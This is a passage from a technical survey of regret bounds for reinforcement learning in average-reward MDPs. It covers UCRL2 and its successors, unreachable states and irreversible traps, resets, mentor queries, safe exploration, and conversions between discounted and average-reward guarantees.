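Bourel, Maillard and Talebi (2020), in *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, refine the use of D. In each state, only the range of w over the possible next states matters, so their bound for UCRL3 contains a local diameter, the longest travel time between those next states. They also report that, in simulations, UCRL2 and its variants take a long time to learn anything useful, and that UCRL3 shortens this initial phase by about a factor of ten.

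Zhang and Ji (2019), in *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function*, removed the remaining sqrt(S). If the agent knew the optimal bias h, it would need to estimate only one expected value for each state-action pair, as with the bonus in MBIE-EB, instead of a whole distribution over S states. It does not know h, but its own trajectories provide evidence about differences in h, because under optimal play the expected total of reward minus rho* on the way from s to s' equals h(s) - h(s'). In the stay-or-move MDP, moving from A to B takes one step and earns 0 when rho* is 1, which gives the correct difference of -1.

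Their algorithm, EBF, rules out optimistic models whose bias conflicts with such evidence. Given an upper bound H on the span of the bias, its regret is of order sqrt(HSAT), and they derive sqrt(DSAT) for MDPs with a finite diameter. EBF has to solve an optimisation problem for which they give no efficient method. They also found a mistake in an earlier proof by Agrawal and Jia, which claimed to remove the factor of sqrt(S) by a different approach.

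It is less clear which algorithm first matched the lower bound efficiently and without prior knowledge. Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*, state a bound of order sqrt(DSAT) for their algorithm UCRL-V in any communicating MDP. But Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, write that no earlier method had met all these requirements at once. Their comparison of algorithms omits UCRL-V, as does the more recent one by Zamir and colleagues.

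Boone and Zhang's algorithm, PMEVI-DT, keeps UCRL2's episodes but changes extended value iteration. After each round, the agent adjusts the values to fit what it has learned about the bias, and it limits how much optimistic transitions can increase the values. In the table, sp is the span of the optimal bias, which is at most D, and all bounds omit logarithms.

| Algorithm | Regret for large T | Needs a bound on the span | Efficient method known |
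|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2, Jaksch and colleagues | D S sqrt(AT) | no | yes |
| UCRL2B, Fruit and colleagues | sqrt(D G S A T) | no | yes |
| EBF, Zhang and Ji | sqrt(H S A T) | yes | no |
| PMEVI-DT, Boone and Zhang | sqrt(sp S A T) | no | yes |
| FOCUS, Zamir and colleagues | sqrt(sp S A T) | no | yes |

Zamir and colleagues calculate that PMEVI-DT's guarantee reaches the optimal rate only once T is at least sp^10 S^40 A^20, which is about 10^74 steps for 20 states, 4 actions and a span of 10. Their own algorithm, which plans with a discount factor of 1 - 1/T and exploration bonuses, needs about sp^2 S^3 A steps, or 3.2 million in the same case, up to constants and logarithms. If the agent knows the span, this falls to sp S^3 A, or 320,000. They also prove that some of the gap between knowing and not knowing the span is unavoidable. Without that knowledge, every algorithm's regret bound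 must contain an additional term of at least order sp^2 S A, whereas an agent that knows the span can achieve an additional term that grows only linearly with it.

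## Learning when some states cannot be reached or left

An MDP has infinite diameter if some state cannot be reached from another. This can happen because the designer listed a state that the agent can never enter, or because the agent can take a step that it can never undo.

A state the agent can never enter does not change the best reward available to it, but it can make UCRL2's regret grow in proportion to T. Several later algorithms avoid this. An irreversible step can permanently lower the best available reward, and in that case no algorithm can guarantee low regret without outside information.

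### States that exist only on paper

Unreachable states are common because designers often build a state space by combining variables. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) gives several examples. In Taxi, a standard test problem, a state combines the positions of the taxi and the passenger with the destination, which gives 500 states, of which 100 can never occur. In Mountain Car, a state is a position and a velocity. A car at the left edge of the track cannot be moving right, because it would have to have started beyond the edge. To guarantee a finite diameter, a designer would have to list every reachable state and no others.

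An MDP with an unreachable state is still weakly communicating if that state leads into the rest of the MDP, but it is multichain if the state leads only to itself. The agent never visits the state, so it cannot tell which case it is in.

### Why UCRL2 keeps looking

In a simple example, an agent is always in state x, where action a gives a reward of 0.5, action b gives 0, and both lead back to x. The designer has also listed a state u, but no action in x leads there, so the optimal gain is 0.5. The agent knows the two rewards but nothing about u or the transitions.

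After n tries of an action, all of which returned to x, UCRL2's confidence interval still allows a probability of moving to u of

    p(n) = (1/2) sqrt( 14 S log(2 A t_k / delta) / n )

or 1 if that is smaller. The agent has never been in u, so its plausible set includes MDPs in which u gives a reward of 1 forever. Gain ignores the journey to u, so in the optimistic model both actions have a gain of 1, however small p(n) is.

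Extended value iteration then favours the action that loses the least reward on the way to u. The agent expects the journey to take 1/p(n) steps, and it misses 0.5 at each step with a and 1 with b:

    cost of going by a = 0.5 / p(n_a)
    cost of going by b = 1 / p(n_b)

The costs are equal when n_a = 4 n_b, so the agent switches to b whenever it has tried a more than four times as often. An episode ends when one of the counts doubles, so once both counts are large, n_a/n_b stays between 2 and 8. The agent spends between a ninth and a third of its steps on the worthless action b, and its regret grows by 0.06 to 0.17 a step forever.

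Sharper confidence intervals do not help. With Bernstein's inequality, the allowed probability of a never-observed transition shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/sqrt(n), but the two actions then balance at n_a = 2 n_b, so the learner still takes b in about a third of all steps.

UCRL2's regret proof fails here because it bounds the difference between two states' optimistic values by the time the agent needs to travel between them. The agent cannot reach u, so this bound does not apply, and the optimistic value of u exceeds that of x by an amount that grows as the square root of the number of tries. The regret bound multiplies this difference by another factor of order sqrt(T), and the product is of order T.

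MBIE does not have this problem. With gamma = 0.9, a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching u raises an action's value by at most 0.009, and this increase goes to zero as the confidence interval shrinks.

A state that is merely hard to reach can also cause trouble. In *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning*, Fruit, Pirotta and colleagues (2018) tested UCRL on a three-state problem in which one action leads to a poor state with a small probability. The diameter is about one over that probability, while the span of the optimal bias stays near 1. After 25 million steps, UCRL's regret was roughly proportional to the diameter. When they set the probability to 0, its regret became linear in T.

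### Capping the span

The span of the bias is finite in every weakly communicating MDP, so an agent can use it to rule out models in which an unseen state is implausibly good. Suppose the agent considers only models in which no state's bias exceeds another's by more than H. In the example, the best gain it can now expect from each action is

    a:  0.5 + H p(n_a)
    b:  0   + H p(n_b)

The unseen state now acts as an exploration bonus that shrinks with the number of tries, as in MBIE-EB. The agent stops trying b once H p(n_b) is below 0.5, which takes about 28 H^2 log(4t/delta) tries. With H = 1, delta = 0.05 and a million steps, this is about 510 tries, or up to twice that because each episode can double the count. UCRL2 would try b more than 100,000 times.

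Bartlett and Tewari introduced this idea in an algorithm called REGAL. At the start of each episode, the agent chooses the plausible MDP with the highest value of

    optimal gain  -  C * (span of its optimal bias)

and follows the policy that is optimal there. The right constant C depends on how often the agent will visit each state-action pair during the coming episode, which it cannot know. A second version, REGAL.C, replaces the penalty with a fixed cap H that the user supplies. If H is at least the true span, the regret is of order H S sqrt(AT) up to logarithms, in any weakly communicating MDP.

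No one has found an efficient way to carry out REGAL.C's search. A third version, REGAL.D, was meant to work without knowing the span, by guessing the length of each episode and doubling the guess when it proved too short. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric reported an error in its proof in 2018. The proof uses the fact that an episode is at most as long as the guess, but applies it to a term with a minus sign, which reverses the inequality. They tried to repair the proof and failed.

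SCAL, the algorithm in the paper with the three-state test, makes the cap practical. It runs extended value iteration as UCRL2 does, but after each round it lowers any state's value that is more than c above the smallest value to exactly that level. Two small changes to the optimistic model ensure that the iteration converges and that the lowered values correspond to an actual policy. SCAL lets plausible rewards go down to 0, and gives every action a tiny probability of leading to one fixed state. If c is at least the true span, the regret is of order

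    max(1, c) sqrt( G S A T log(T/delta) )

where G is again the largest number of possible next states for any pair. SCAL learned quickly in the three-state test, even with an infinite diameter.

But the cap has to be high enough. Suppose staying in A gives 0.5 instead of 0 in the stay-or-move MDP. The optimal policy still moves to B and stays there, with a gain of 1 and a span of 1. With c = 0.8, the best policy within the cap always moves from A but also leaves B with probability 1/9 at each step. Its gain is 0.8, so an agent that converges to it loses 0.2 per step forever. SCAL has no regret guarantee when c is too low, and finding a good value for c may be as hard as removing the unreachable states by hand.

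Posterior sampling has the same problem. The agent draws an MDP from its current beliefs, instead of choosing an optimistic one, and follows the policy that is optimal for it. Some regret bounds for this method grow with the largest span among all MDPs the agent considers possible. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric consider two states with rewards 0 and 1, where the agent switches state with an unknown probability theta. The span is 1/(2 theta), so if the agent considers every positive theta possible, the largest span is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

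### Ignoring transitions that never happen

TUCRL (truncated UCRL) needs no cap. Running UCRL2 only on the states that the agent has visited would be the simplest way to ignore unreachable states, but the agent might then miss a good state that it could reach. In the stay-or-move MDP, an agent that started in A and happened to stay there would never learn that B exists.

TUCRL therefore removes the transitions to unseen states only for actions that the agent has tried often. At the start of an episode at step t, it sets the probability of moving from a pair to any unvisited state to 0 if

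    (number of tries) - 1  >  sqrt( t / (S A) )

For pairs with fewer tries, the agent still treats the transitions as possible. The threshold rises with t, so the agent reconsiders every action from time to time. In the example with the unseen state u, the threshold is 500 tries after a million steps. Once the agent has tried b more often than this, it ignores u until t has grown enough for the threshold to catch up. If an exploratory episode doubles the count, catching up takes about four times as many steps as before. Of the first million steps, the agent spends at most about 2,800 on pairs below the threshold.

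Fruit and colleagues show that TUCRL remains optimistic even though it may remove a transition that exists. Let D_C be the diameter of the communicating part of the MDP. If some unvisited state is reachable, the agent can get to it in at most D_C steps on average, so some state-action pair must lead from the visited states to an unvisited one with probability at least 1/D_C. Once the agent has tried every pair in the visited states often enough, its confidence intervals rule out such a pair, so the remaining unvisited states are unreachable. Until then, TUCRL still allows at least one pair to lead to an unvisited state, and the optimistic gain is 1, which is at least as high as the true gain.

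Up to constants, the regret is at most

    D_C sqrt( G_C S_C A T log(SAT/delta) )  +  D_C^2 S^3 A log^2(SAT/delta)

with high probability, where S_C is the number of communicating states and G_C is the largest number of next states from any of them. The main term does not depend on the unreachable states at all. The second term covers an early phase in which regret may grow linearly.

Fruit and colleagues tested TUCRL on Taxi, averaging over 20 runs. With the 100 unreachable states included, UCRL's regret grew linearly, while TUCRL learned. When they removed those states, TUCRL did slightly worse than UCRL. SCAL did better than TUCRL because it was given a bound on the span. These experiments do not test the theorem directly, because they used confidence intervals shrunk to 1% of their theoretical width.

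TUCRL's theorem requires the agent to start in the communicating part of the MDP, although the abstract describes the algorithm as working in any finite MDP. The extension to multichain MDPs requires that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. TUCRL therefore handles unreachable states but not traps.

### A state that might be reachable

No learner can be sure that a state is unreachable, because the probability of reaching it might be very small. Fruit and colleagues use this to prove a limit on every algorithm. Suppose we change the example with state x so that b leads to u with probability e and the agent can stay in u for a reward of 1 per step. If e is positive, the optimal gain is 1. If e = 0, the optimal gain is 0.5 and the agent should always choose a.

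They prove that no algorithm can do both of the following:

- For every positive e, bring regret below T/6 after a number of steps polynomial in 1/e.
- For e = 0, keep regret below a power of log T.

To keep its regret logarithmic when e = 0, an agent can try b only about log T times. Suppose it tries b 10 ln T times in T steps. If e is 0.001 instead, it needs about 1,000 tries to reach u, which it will not have made until about step 10^43. Until then it usually loses half a unit of reward per step.

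TUCRL meets the first condition, so it cannot meet the second. In the three-state test with an infinite diameter, its regret grew roughly as the square root of T, with occasional jumps when it reopened the transitions to the unseen state. SCAL's regret appeared to grow logarithmically. SCAL caps the span at c, which rules out every e between 0 and 1/c because the span would then be 1/e, which is greater than c. If e is in that range, SCAL has no guarantee.

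### The price of not knowing the span

In 2018, Fruit and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could replace the diameter with the span in its regret bound without knowing the span. They suggested that the error in REGAL.D's proof might mean it could not. Boone and Zhang proved in 2024 that an efficient algorithm can.

Their algorithm, PMEVI-DT, uses a cap of T^(1/5), which grows with the length of the run and exceeds any fixed span once T is large enough. For a span of 10, this takes 100,000 steps, although the regret bound reaches the optimal rate much later. FOCUS, the 2026 algorithm by Zamir and colleagues, uses the cap sqrt(T/(S^3 A)) when the span is unknown. A higher cap means more exploration, and this one adds about sqrt(SAT) to the regret, which is no more than the main term if the span is at least 1.

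The table compares algorithms that work with an infinite diameter. Here sp is the span of the optimal bias, and the bounds omit logarithms.

| Algorithm | What the agent must know | Regret for large T | Efficient method known |
|---|---|---|---|
| REGAL.C | a cap H of at least sp | H S sqrt(AT) | no |
| SCAL | a cap c of at least sp | max(1, c) sqrt(G S A T) | yes |
| TUCRL | that it starts in the communicating part | D_C sqrt(G_C S_C A T) | yes |
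| PMEVI-DT | T | sqrt(sp S A T) | yes |
| FOCUS | T and the rewards | sqrt((sp + 1) S A T) | yes |

The theorems for PMEVI-DT and FOCUS assume a weakly communicating MDP, but they also cover unreachable states that lead only to themselves, as long as the reachable part is weakly communicating. The agent never visits these states, so we can make every action in them lead to the reachable state with the highest bias without changing anything the agent observes. The new MDP is weakly communicating, and its bias span is at most 1 larger than that of the reachable part.

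Not knowing the span still adds a term of at least order sp^2 S A to the regret bound. Zamir and colleagues show why with two MDPs, each with two states. In both, the action "stay" gives a reward of 0.5 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. Trying to leave state 1 gives 0 and moves the agent to state 2 with probability 1/B. In the first MDP, "stay" keeps the agent in state 2, so the optimal gain is 1 and the span is B. In the second, "stay" sends the agent from state 2 back to state 1, so the optimal policy never leaves state 1 and the span is 0.5.

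The agent can tell the two MDPs apart only by reaching state 2, which takes B attempts on average, and it gives up half a unit of reward on each attempt. With B = 1,000, an agent in the second MDP has to give up on the order of 500 units of reward to check that it is not in the first. An agent that knows the span is at most 0.5 can skip the check.

Suppose an algorithm had regret of order sqrt(sp T) + sp^alpha, with alpha below 2, without knowing the span. Let B be a large multiple of sqrt(T). In the first MDP, this bound is well below T/4 for large T, so the agent must usually reach state 2. It must then make on the order of B attempts in the second MDP as well, and lose an amount proportional to B. But the bound there is only about sqrt(T), which is smaller, so no algorithm can achieve it in both MDPs. With a generative model, researchers have found no such gap between knowing and not knowing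 the span.

### Listing the reachable states

An agent can also identify the states that are not transient before it starts to optimise. Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process*, study an agent that must output a near-optimal policy after a single run in a weakly communicating MDP. The agent follows a policy that gives every action a positive probability until it has almost certainly left the transient states for good. It then records every state it visits until the list is very likely complete, and learns a policy for those states. It then adjusts the policy so that it also works from the transient states.

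The number of samples grows as 1/epsilon^2 for the value-based method and as 1/epsilon^4 for the policy-based method. These are the first bounds of this kind for a single run under weak communication. They also depend on how long the exploring policy takes to visit every recurrent state, which can be far longer than the diameter. For example, suppose 21 states form a row, and one action moves the agent a step forward while another sends it back to the start. The diameter is 20, but an agent choosing at random needs about 2.1 million steps on average to reach the end. The version of the method that needs no prior knowledge of such quantities covers only communicating MDPs.

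### When a step cannot be undone

R-MAX, UCRL2 and MBIE do not protect an agent from traps. The example with two one-way doors showed that no learner can guarantee sublinear regret when it must make an irreversible choice without knowing where each option leads. Caution does not solve the problem either, even for an agent that already has a good option.

In the MDP with the "quit" action, the agent can earn 0.9 a step by staying in B, and quitting from A leads to a room it can never leave. Suppose there are two versions of this MDP, one in which the room gives a reward of 0 at every step and one in which it gives 1. The two versions look the same until the agent quits. Let f be the expected fraction of steps the agent spends in the room.

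    regret per step if the room gives 0:  at least 0.9 f
    regret per step if the room gives 1:  at least 0.1 (1 - f)

Whatever the agent does, at least one of these losses is 0.09 or more. An agent that never quits loses 0.1 a step in the version with the good room, and one that quits at once loses 0.9 a step in the other version. More data from A and B does not help, because it contains no information about the room.

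Recent work on multichain MDPs is consistent with this, because it makes stronger assumptions or proves weaker guarantees. Yu and Heidt's October 2026 method requires the transition graph as input, which lists the states that each action can lead to but not the probabilities.

1. Use the graph to divide the MDP into groups of states within which the agent can keep moving around indefinitely, plus transient states. This is a decomposition that John Bather introduced in the 1970s.
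2. In each group, learn the best gain the agent can get by remaining there.
3. Treat each group as a single state, and decide whether the agent should remain or leave through a particular action.

In the "quit" example, A and B form one group once the action "quit" is set aside, and the room forms another. If the room gives 0, the algorithm compares 0.9 for staying with 0 for leaving. Yu and Heidt prove that, with probability 1, the estimates converge to the optimal gain from every state and the policy becomes optimal after a finite time. The guarantee is asymptotic and requires data from all the relevant groups. They note that a single run may not provide this data, so the agent may need several runs or a simulator.

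The agent can learn from the graph that quitting is irreversible, but not whether the room is worth entering. Yu and Heidt suggest that an agent could in principle learn the graph by exploring. In a single run, however, it could only discover that quitting is irreversible by quitting.

*Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, from February 2026, compares its learner with the best policy among those that give every action a positive probability. This benchmark can be very weak when there are traps. In the "quit" example with the bad room, every such policy eventually quits, so the benchmark is 0, while staying in B earns 0.9. The example with two one-way doors does not have this problem, because a policy can choose the good door with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The sample-based version of the learner uses a generative model.

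### Resets

Letting the agent start again is one way to make an irreversible step harmless. Claude-Nicolas Fiechter's 1994 model allows such resets, and in it a learner can output a policy that is near-optimal from the start state after a polynomial number of steps. In the two-door example, the learner can try one door, reset, and then try the other.

Resets also restore the assumption behind UCRL2. If every state has a reset action that leads to the start state, the agent can get from any reachable state to any other by resetting first, so the reachable part of the MDP is communicating. Its diameter is at most one step more than the time the agent needs to get from the start to the state that takes longest to reach. In the "quit" example, a reset to A gives a diameter of 2, so a visit to the bad room wastes a few steps instead of the rest of the run.

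Episodic tasks have resets built in, and simulators and games usually provide them. Elsewhere, something outside the agent has to reset it, such as a person who carries a robot back up a slope. A reset cannot undo damage that the model's states and rewards don't represent.

### Asking a mentor

An agent can ask an advisor for help avoiding mistakes instead of undoing them. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Vanessa Kosoy, 2019) proves a regret bound for a single run in MDPs with traps when the agent may let an advisor choose some of its actions. The advisor never enters a trap and chooses an optimal action with at least some fixed probability. The agent considers a finite number of possible MDPs and delegates when it is not confident enough that an action is safe.

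The advisor provides the information missing in the "quit" example. The advisor never quits if the room is bad, but if the room is good, the advisor quits with positive probability whenever the agent delegates in A. This difference lets an agent that delegates repeatedly avoid the bad room without giving up the good one.

Asking a mentor for help is useful only if the agent can eventually stop. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent that can make a limited number of queries and apply each answer to similar situations. They prove that, in general, any algorithm must either keep asking at a constant rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that a standard online learner could learn, the agent's query rate and average regret both go to zero. Plaut and colleagues later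 extended this approach to MDPs with irreversible transitions. Their guarantee compares the agent with the mentor, so it is only as good as the mentor's policy.

### Exploring only where return is possible

An agent without resets or a mentor can restrict itself to actions that it believes it can undo. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) call a policy safe if, under the agent's beliefs about the transition probabilities, the agent keeps a high enough probability of being able to return. They use "ergodicity" to mean that every state can be reached from every other under some policy. This report calls an MDP with that property communicating.

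"Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes" (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) proves that optimising over all safe policies is NP-hard. Its algorithm instead efficiently searches a smaller set of safe policies, which may not include the best one. Within this set, the agent can use ordinary exploration bonuses. In simulations that included exploring Martian terrain, the method explored better than standard methods, which could leave the agent stuck.

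If the agent knows exactly which actions it can undo, removing the others leaves a communicating MDP around its starting point, and UCRL2's bound applies there. The bound then limits regret relative to the best policy that never takes an irreversible action. In the "quit" example, the agent earns 0.9 per step and never finds out whether the room would have given a reward of 1.

A limit on long-run averages does not have the same effect. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* studies an agent that must keep a second long-run average, such as a measure of safety, above a threshold. It bounds both the regret and the total violation of the threshold by order T^(2/3), but it assumes weak communication, which excludes traps.

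An agent can restrict exploration in this way only if it knows something about an action before trying it. Moldovan and Abbeel's agent gets this knowledge from its initial beliefs, such as a rough map of the terrain. Yu and Heidt's transition graph would also supply it. If an agent initially believes that any untried action may be irreversible, and it accepts no risk, it can only repeat what it has already done.

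## Moving a bound between discounted and average reward

UCRL2 needs about D^2 S^2 A / epsilon^2 steps to bring its average regret below epsilon, and MBIE follows a policy more than epsilon worse than optimal on at most about S^2 A / (epsilon^3 (1 - gamma)^6) steps. Replacing 1/(1 - gamma) by D does not turn one bound into the other, because they use different units and benchmarks. MBIE's epsilon is an amount of total discounted reward, which can be as large as 1/(1 - gamma), while UCRL2's epsilon is reward per step. Strehl and Littman compare the learner with the optimal value of the states the learner visits, while UCRL2's regret compares it with the reward the optimal policy would earn along its own path.

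The number of bad steps and the regret can differ widely. In the earlier example with gamma = 0, an agent that always stays in A takes no bad steps, but its regret grows by 1 a step. Jaksch and colleagues point this out, and they also consider the discounted score less natural because it adds up the losses at all steps with equal weight, which goes against the idea of discounting.

The same thing happens with less extreme values of gamma. In the first of the two MDPs that Zamir and colleagues use, the agent can take 0.5 a step in state 1 or give it up for about B attempts to reach state 2, which pays 1 forever. The diameter is B. An agent in state 1 that keeps trying to leave, and then stays in state 2, has a discounted value that, multiplied by 1 - gamma, equals

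    gamma / ( gamma + B (1 - gamma) )

The figure is 0.5 for an agent that stays in state 1, so leaving is better only if 1/(1 - gamma) is above B + 1. With B = 1,000 and gamma = 0.999, 1/(1 - gamma) is 1,000, so the best discounted policy is to stay in state 1 forever. A learner that follows this policy never takes a bad step under the discounted criterion, but its average-reward regret grows by 0.5 a step.

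### How close discounted value comes to the gain

In a communicating MDP, the difference between the two criteria shrinks as gamma approaches 1, and the optimality equation shows how fast. The equation implies that the reward of any action in state s is at most rho* + h(s) minus the expected bias of the next state. If we add up these inequalities along a policy's path, with discounting, we get

    V(pi, s)  <=  rho*/(1 - gamma)  +  h(s)  -  (a weighted average of h over later states)

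with equality for a policy that always takes an action attaining the maximum in the equation. The last two terms differ by at most the span of the bias, so

    | (1 - gamma) V*(s) - rho* |  <=  (1 - gamma) * span  <=  (1 - gamma) D

In the stay-or-move MDP, (1 - gamma) V*(A) is gamma and rho* is 1, so the bound is exact.

To bring the difference below epsilon, we can set 1/(1 - gamma) = D/epsilon. With B = 1,000 and epsilon = 0.1, this gives gamma = 0.9999. The scaled value of leaving state 1 is then 0.91, which is within 0.1 of the gain, so leaving is worthwhile under the discounted objective.

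Similarly, a fixed policy's gain and its scaled discounted value differ by at most (1 - gamma) times the span of *that policy's* discounted value. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves this for MDPs in which an adversary can vary the transition probabilities within limits. For a poor policy, the span can be close to 1/(1 - gamma), which makes the bound useless. A policy that is near-optimal from every state has a span close to that of V*, so its gain is near-optimal too. MBIE's theorem covers only the learner's current state, so for MBIE the conversion has to use the rewards the learner collects.

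### MBIE's bound in average-reward terms

The following conversion is a derivation from the published theorems, and it ignores constants and logarithms.

1. Scale the values to lie between 0 and 1. An error of epsilon in scaled value is an error of epsilon/(1 - gamma) in the original value. Substituting this into MBIE's bound gives S^2 A / (epsilon^3 (1 - gamma)^3) bad steps, a form that Strehl and Littman also state.
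2. Set 1/(1 - gamma) = D/epsilon. The bound becomes

        S^2 A D^3 / epsilon^6

   On all other steps, the learner's scaled value is within 2 epsilon of rho*. MBIE's own error accounts for one epsilon and discounting for the other.
3. Convert values into rewards. Writing V_t for the learner's value at step t, we have

        r_1 + ... + r_T  =  (1 - gamma) (V_1 + ... + V_T)  +  gamma (V_1 - V_(T+1))  -  chance

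   The chance term is a sum of martingale differences, each at most 1/(1 - gamma) in size. Like the middle term, it is negligible per step in a long run.
4. Allow for the bad steps, each of which can lower the sum of scaled values by up to 1. Their effect on the average falls below epsilon once the run is 1/epsilon times longer than the number of bad steps. The average regret is therefore of order epsilon after

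        S^2 A D^3 / epsilon^7   steps.

The figure in step 2 counts bad steps, whereas UCRL2's D^2 S^2 A / epsilon^2 is the length of a whole run, so the comparison uses the figure in step 4. That figure is larger than UCRL2's by a factor of D/epsilon^5. With D = 10, S = 20, A = 4 and epsilon = 0.1, the expressions are 16 trillion for MBIE and 16 million for UCRL2.

Strehl and Littman state their theorem for an epsilon below 1, but the unscaled error here is D. The substitution is valid because their proof works for any error below 1/(1 - gamma). Applying the theorem as written, with an unscaled error of 1, would give S^2 A D^6 / epsilon^6 bad steps.

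Much of the gap comes from MBIE's analysis rather than the conversion. If Ma and Lee's sharper discounted bound also holds for an error as large as D, the same steps give S A D / epsilon^4 + S^2 A D / epsilon^3, or 24 million in the example, which is close to UCRL2's figure. But the first term grows as 1/epsilon^4, while UCRL2's bound grows as 1/epsilon^2, so the converted bound is larger than UCRL2's when epsilon is small.

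### Mixing time against diameter

R-MAX's average-reward theorem has no discount factor, but the mixing time T that the agent receives as input has a similar effect. In the example with B = 1,000, suppose T = 100 and epsilon = 0.1. No policy can average more than 0.5 over 100 steps from state 1, so no policy that mixes within 100 steps has a guaranteed value above 0.6. T must be about 10,000 before the theorem compares the learner with the policy that moves to state 2.

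Jaksch and colleagues' remark that an MDP of diameter D can have a mixing time of about D/epsilon describes the worst case for a communicating MDP. From the optimality equation, a policy that always takes a maximising action earns in T steps, on average,

    T rho*  +  h(s)  -  (expected bias of the final state)

which is at least T rho* minus the span. Its average is therefore within epsilon of rho* after about span/epsilon steps, which is at most D/epsilon. The example reaches this limit, since 1,000/0.1 is 10,000.

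There is no bound in the other direction. If every action gives the same reward, every policy has a mixing time of one step, even if the diameter is infinite. R-MAX can therefore have a good guarantee in an MDP where UCRL2 has none. But the mixing time usually grows as epsilon shrinks, so a bound in terms of the mixing time can depend on epsilon more strongly than it appears to.

### From sample bounds to regret

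Suppose a learner's average regret is at most epsilon after C/epsilon^p steps. For a run of T steps, the smallest epsilon that the bound allows is (C/T)^(1/p), so

    Regret(T)  <=  epsilon T  =  C^(1/p) T^(1 - 1/p)

Jaksch and colleagues describe the bounds for E3 and R-MAX as being of order 1/epsilon^3. This means p = 3, so they conclude that the bounds give regret of order T^(2/3) "at the best", and add that a mixing time of D/epsilon makes the exponent worse. Brafman and Tennenholtz's own analysis has p = 5, which gives regret of order T^(4/5) before the mixing time is taken into account. UCRL2 has p = 2, which gives regret of order the square root of T.

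A limit on the number of bad steps gives less. If there are at most C/epsilon^3 of them, each can lose up to a full unit, and every other step can still lose epsilon:

    Regret(T)  <=  C/epsilon^3  +  epsilon T

The best choice, epsilon = (C/T)^(1/4), gives regret of order T^(3/4). *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) studies the episodic setting with C/epsilon^2 mistakes, where the same calculation gives T^(2/3). It constructs an MDP and an algorithm that satisfy the mistake bound and have regret of that order, so the bound alone does not imply regret of order T^(1/2).

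The guarantee covers only a single epsilon. An agent that loses epsilon/2 in every episode makes no mistakes at level epsilon, yet its regret is linear. MBIE can behave this way because it ignores new observations of a state-action pair after the first m tries. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that such an algorithm "can behave arbitrarily" at other levels of accuracy.

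Dann and colleagues therefore define a stronger guarantee, Uniform-PAC, which limits the number of mistakes for every epsilon at once, with high probability. If, for every epsilon, at most C/epsilon^3 steps lose more than epsilon, then the k-th largest loss is at most (C/k)^(1/3). Summing this over k from 1 to T bounds the regret by about 1.5 C^(1/3) T^(2/3), so the rate is again T^(2/3). With a limit of order 1/epsilon^2, the regret is at most of order sqrt(T). Their algorithm UBEV has such a guarantee for episodic tasks. It needs confidence intervals that hold for every number of tries at once, whereas MBIE's hold only for the first m tries.

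Converting in the opposite direction also fails. UCRL2's intervals contain log t, so the agent tries every action infinitely often and its mistakes have no finite limit. Dann and colleagues prove that, for small enough epsilon, no algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret and a finite limit on mistakes in every two-armed bandit. If the agent gives up on the worse arm after finitely many pulls, there is another bandit where that arm is better but the agent still gives up on it with positive probability, which makes its expected regret there linear.

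### Making the discounted route sharp

Zamir and colleagues avoid counting bad steps. They use the discounted regret that compares each reward with (1 - gamma) V*(s_t). Replacing this benchmark by rho* changes each step by at most 1 - gamma times the span of V*, so in a weakly communicating MDP

    Regret(T)  <=  (1 - gamma) * span(V*) * T  +  discounted regret

The first term is all the error that the conversion adds. They set gamma = 1 - 1/T, which reduces this term to span(V*), and span(V*) is at most twice the span of the bias.

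This only helps if the discounted regret does not grow as gamma approaches 1. The standard optimal bound, sqrt(SAT/(1 - gamma)), becomes T sqrt(SA) at gamma = 1 - 1/T, which is larger than the trivial bound of T. The best choice of 1/(1 - gamma) for that bound is about (D^2 T/(SA))^(1/3), which gives regret of order (DSA)^(1/3) T^(2/3) (also derived here). With DSA = 800 and T = 10^12, this is about 930 million, compared with 28 million for sqrt(DSAT).

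The FOCUS algorithm replaces 1/(1 - gamma) with the span of V*. Like SCAL, it caps the differences between state values. Earlier discounted algorithms started every value at 1/(1 - gamma) and did one round of value iteration per step. With gamma = 1 - 1/T, the values start at T and need about T steps to come down, which is the entire run. FOCUS instead iterates until the values settle each time a state-action pair's count reaches a power of two. With both techniques, it reaches regret of order sqrt(sp S A T). If all moves are deterministic and the agent knows the span, the regret grows only logarithmically with T.

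With a generative model, which lets the learner sample any pair at will, the same problem appeared as an extra factor of 1/epsilon. The optimal discounted sample size, SA/(epsilon^2 (1 - gamma)^3) in unscaled error, becomes SA/(epsilon^2 (1 - gamma)) in scaled error. Setting 1/(1 - gamma) = H/epsilon, where H is a bound on the span, gives SAH/epsilon^3, the rate that researchers had reached in 2022. Zurek and Chen showed in 2024 that one factor of 1/(1 - gamma) can be replaced by H when the MDP is weakly communicating. The remaining factors then cancel and leave SAH/epsilon^2, whatever the discount. Their 2026 paper also removes the logarithms of 1/epsilon. It uses n samples of each pair and sets

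    1/(1 - gamma)  =  sqrt( n H / log(8SA/delta) )

which is again of order H/epsilon, so the learner has to know H. Their 2025 work removes this requirement by testing about log n candidate discount factors on the data, at the price of extra logarithms.

They also analyse a learner that estimates the MDP and solves it without discounting. This learner needs no prior knowledge, but its bound has D in place of H. In the example with D = 10, S = 20 and A = 4, and with delta = 0.05, about 3.9 billion samples are enough for epsilon = 0.1. UCRL2's corresponding guarantee requires 1.15 trillion steps, but UCRL2 learns from a single run, and the reward it collects while learning counts.

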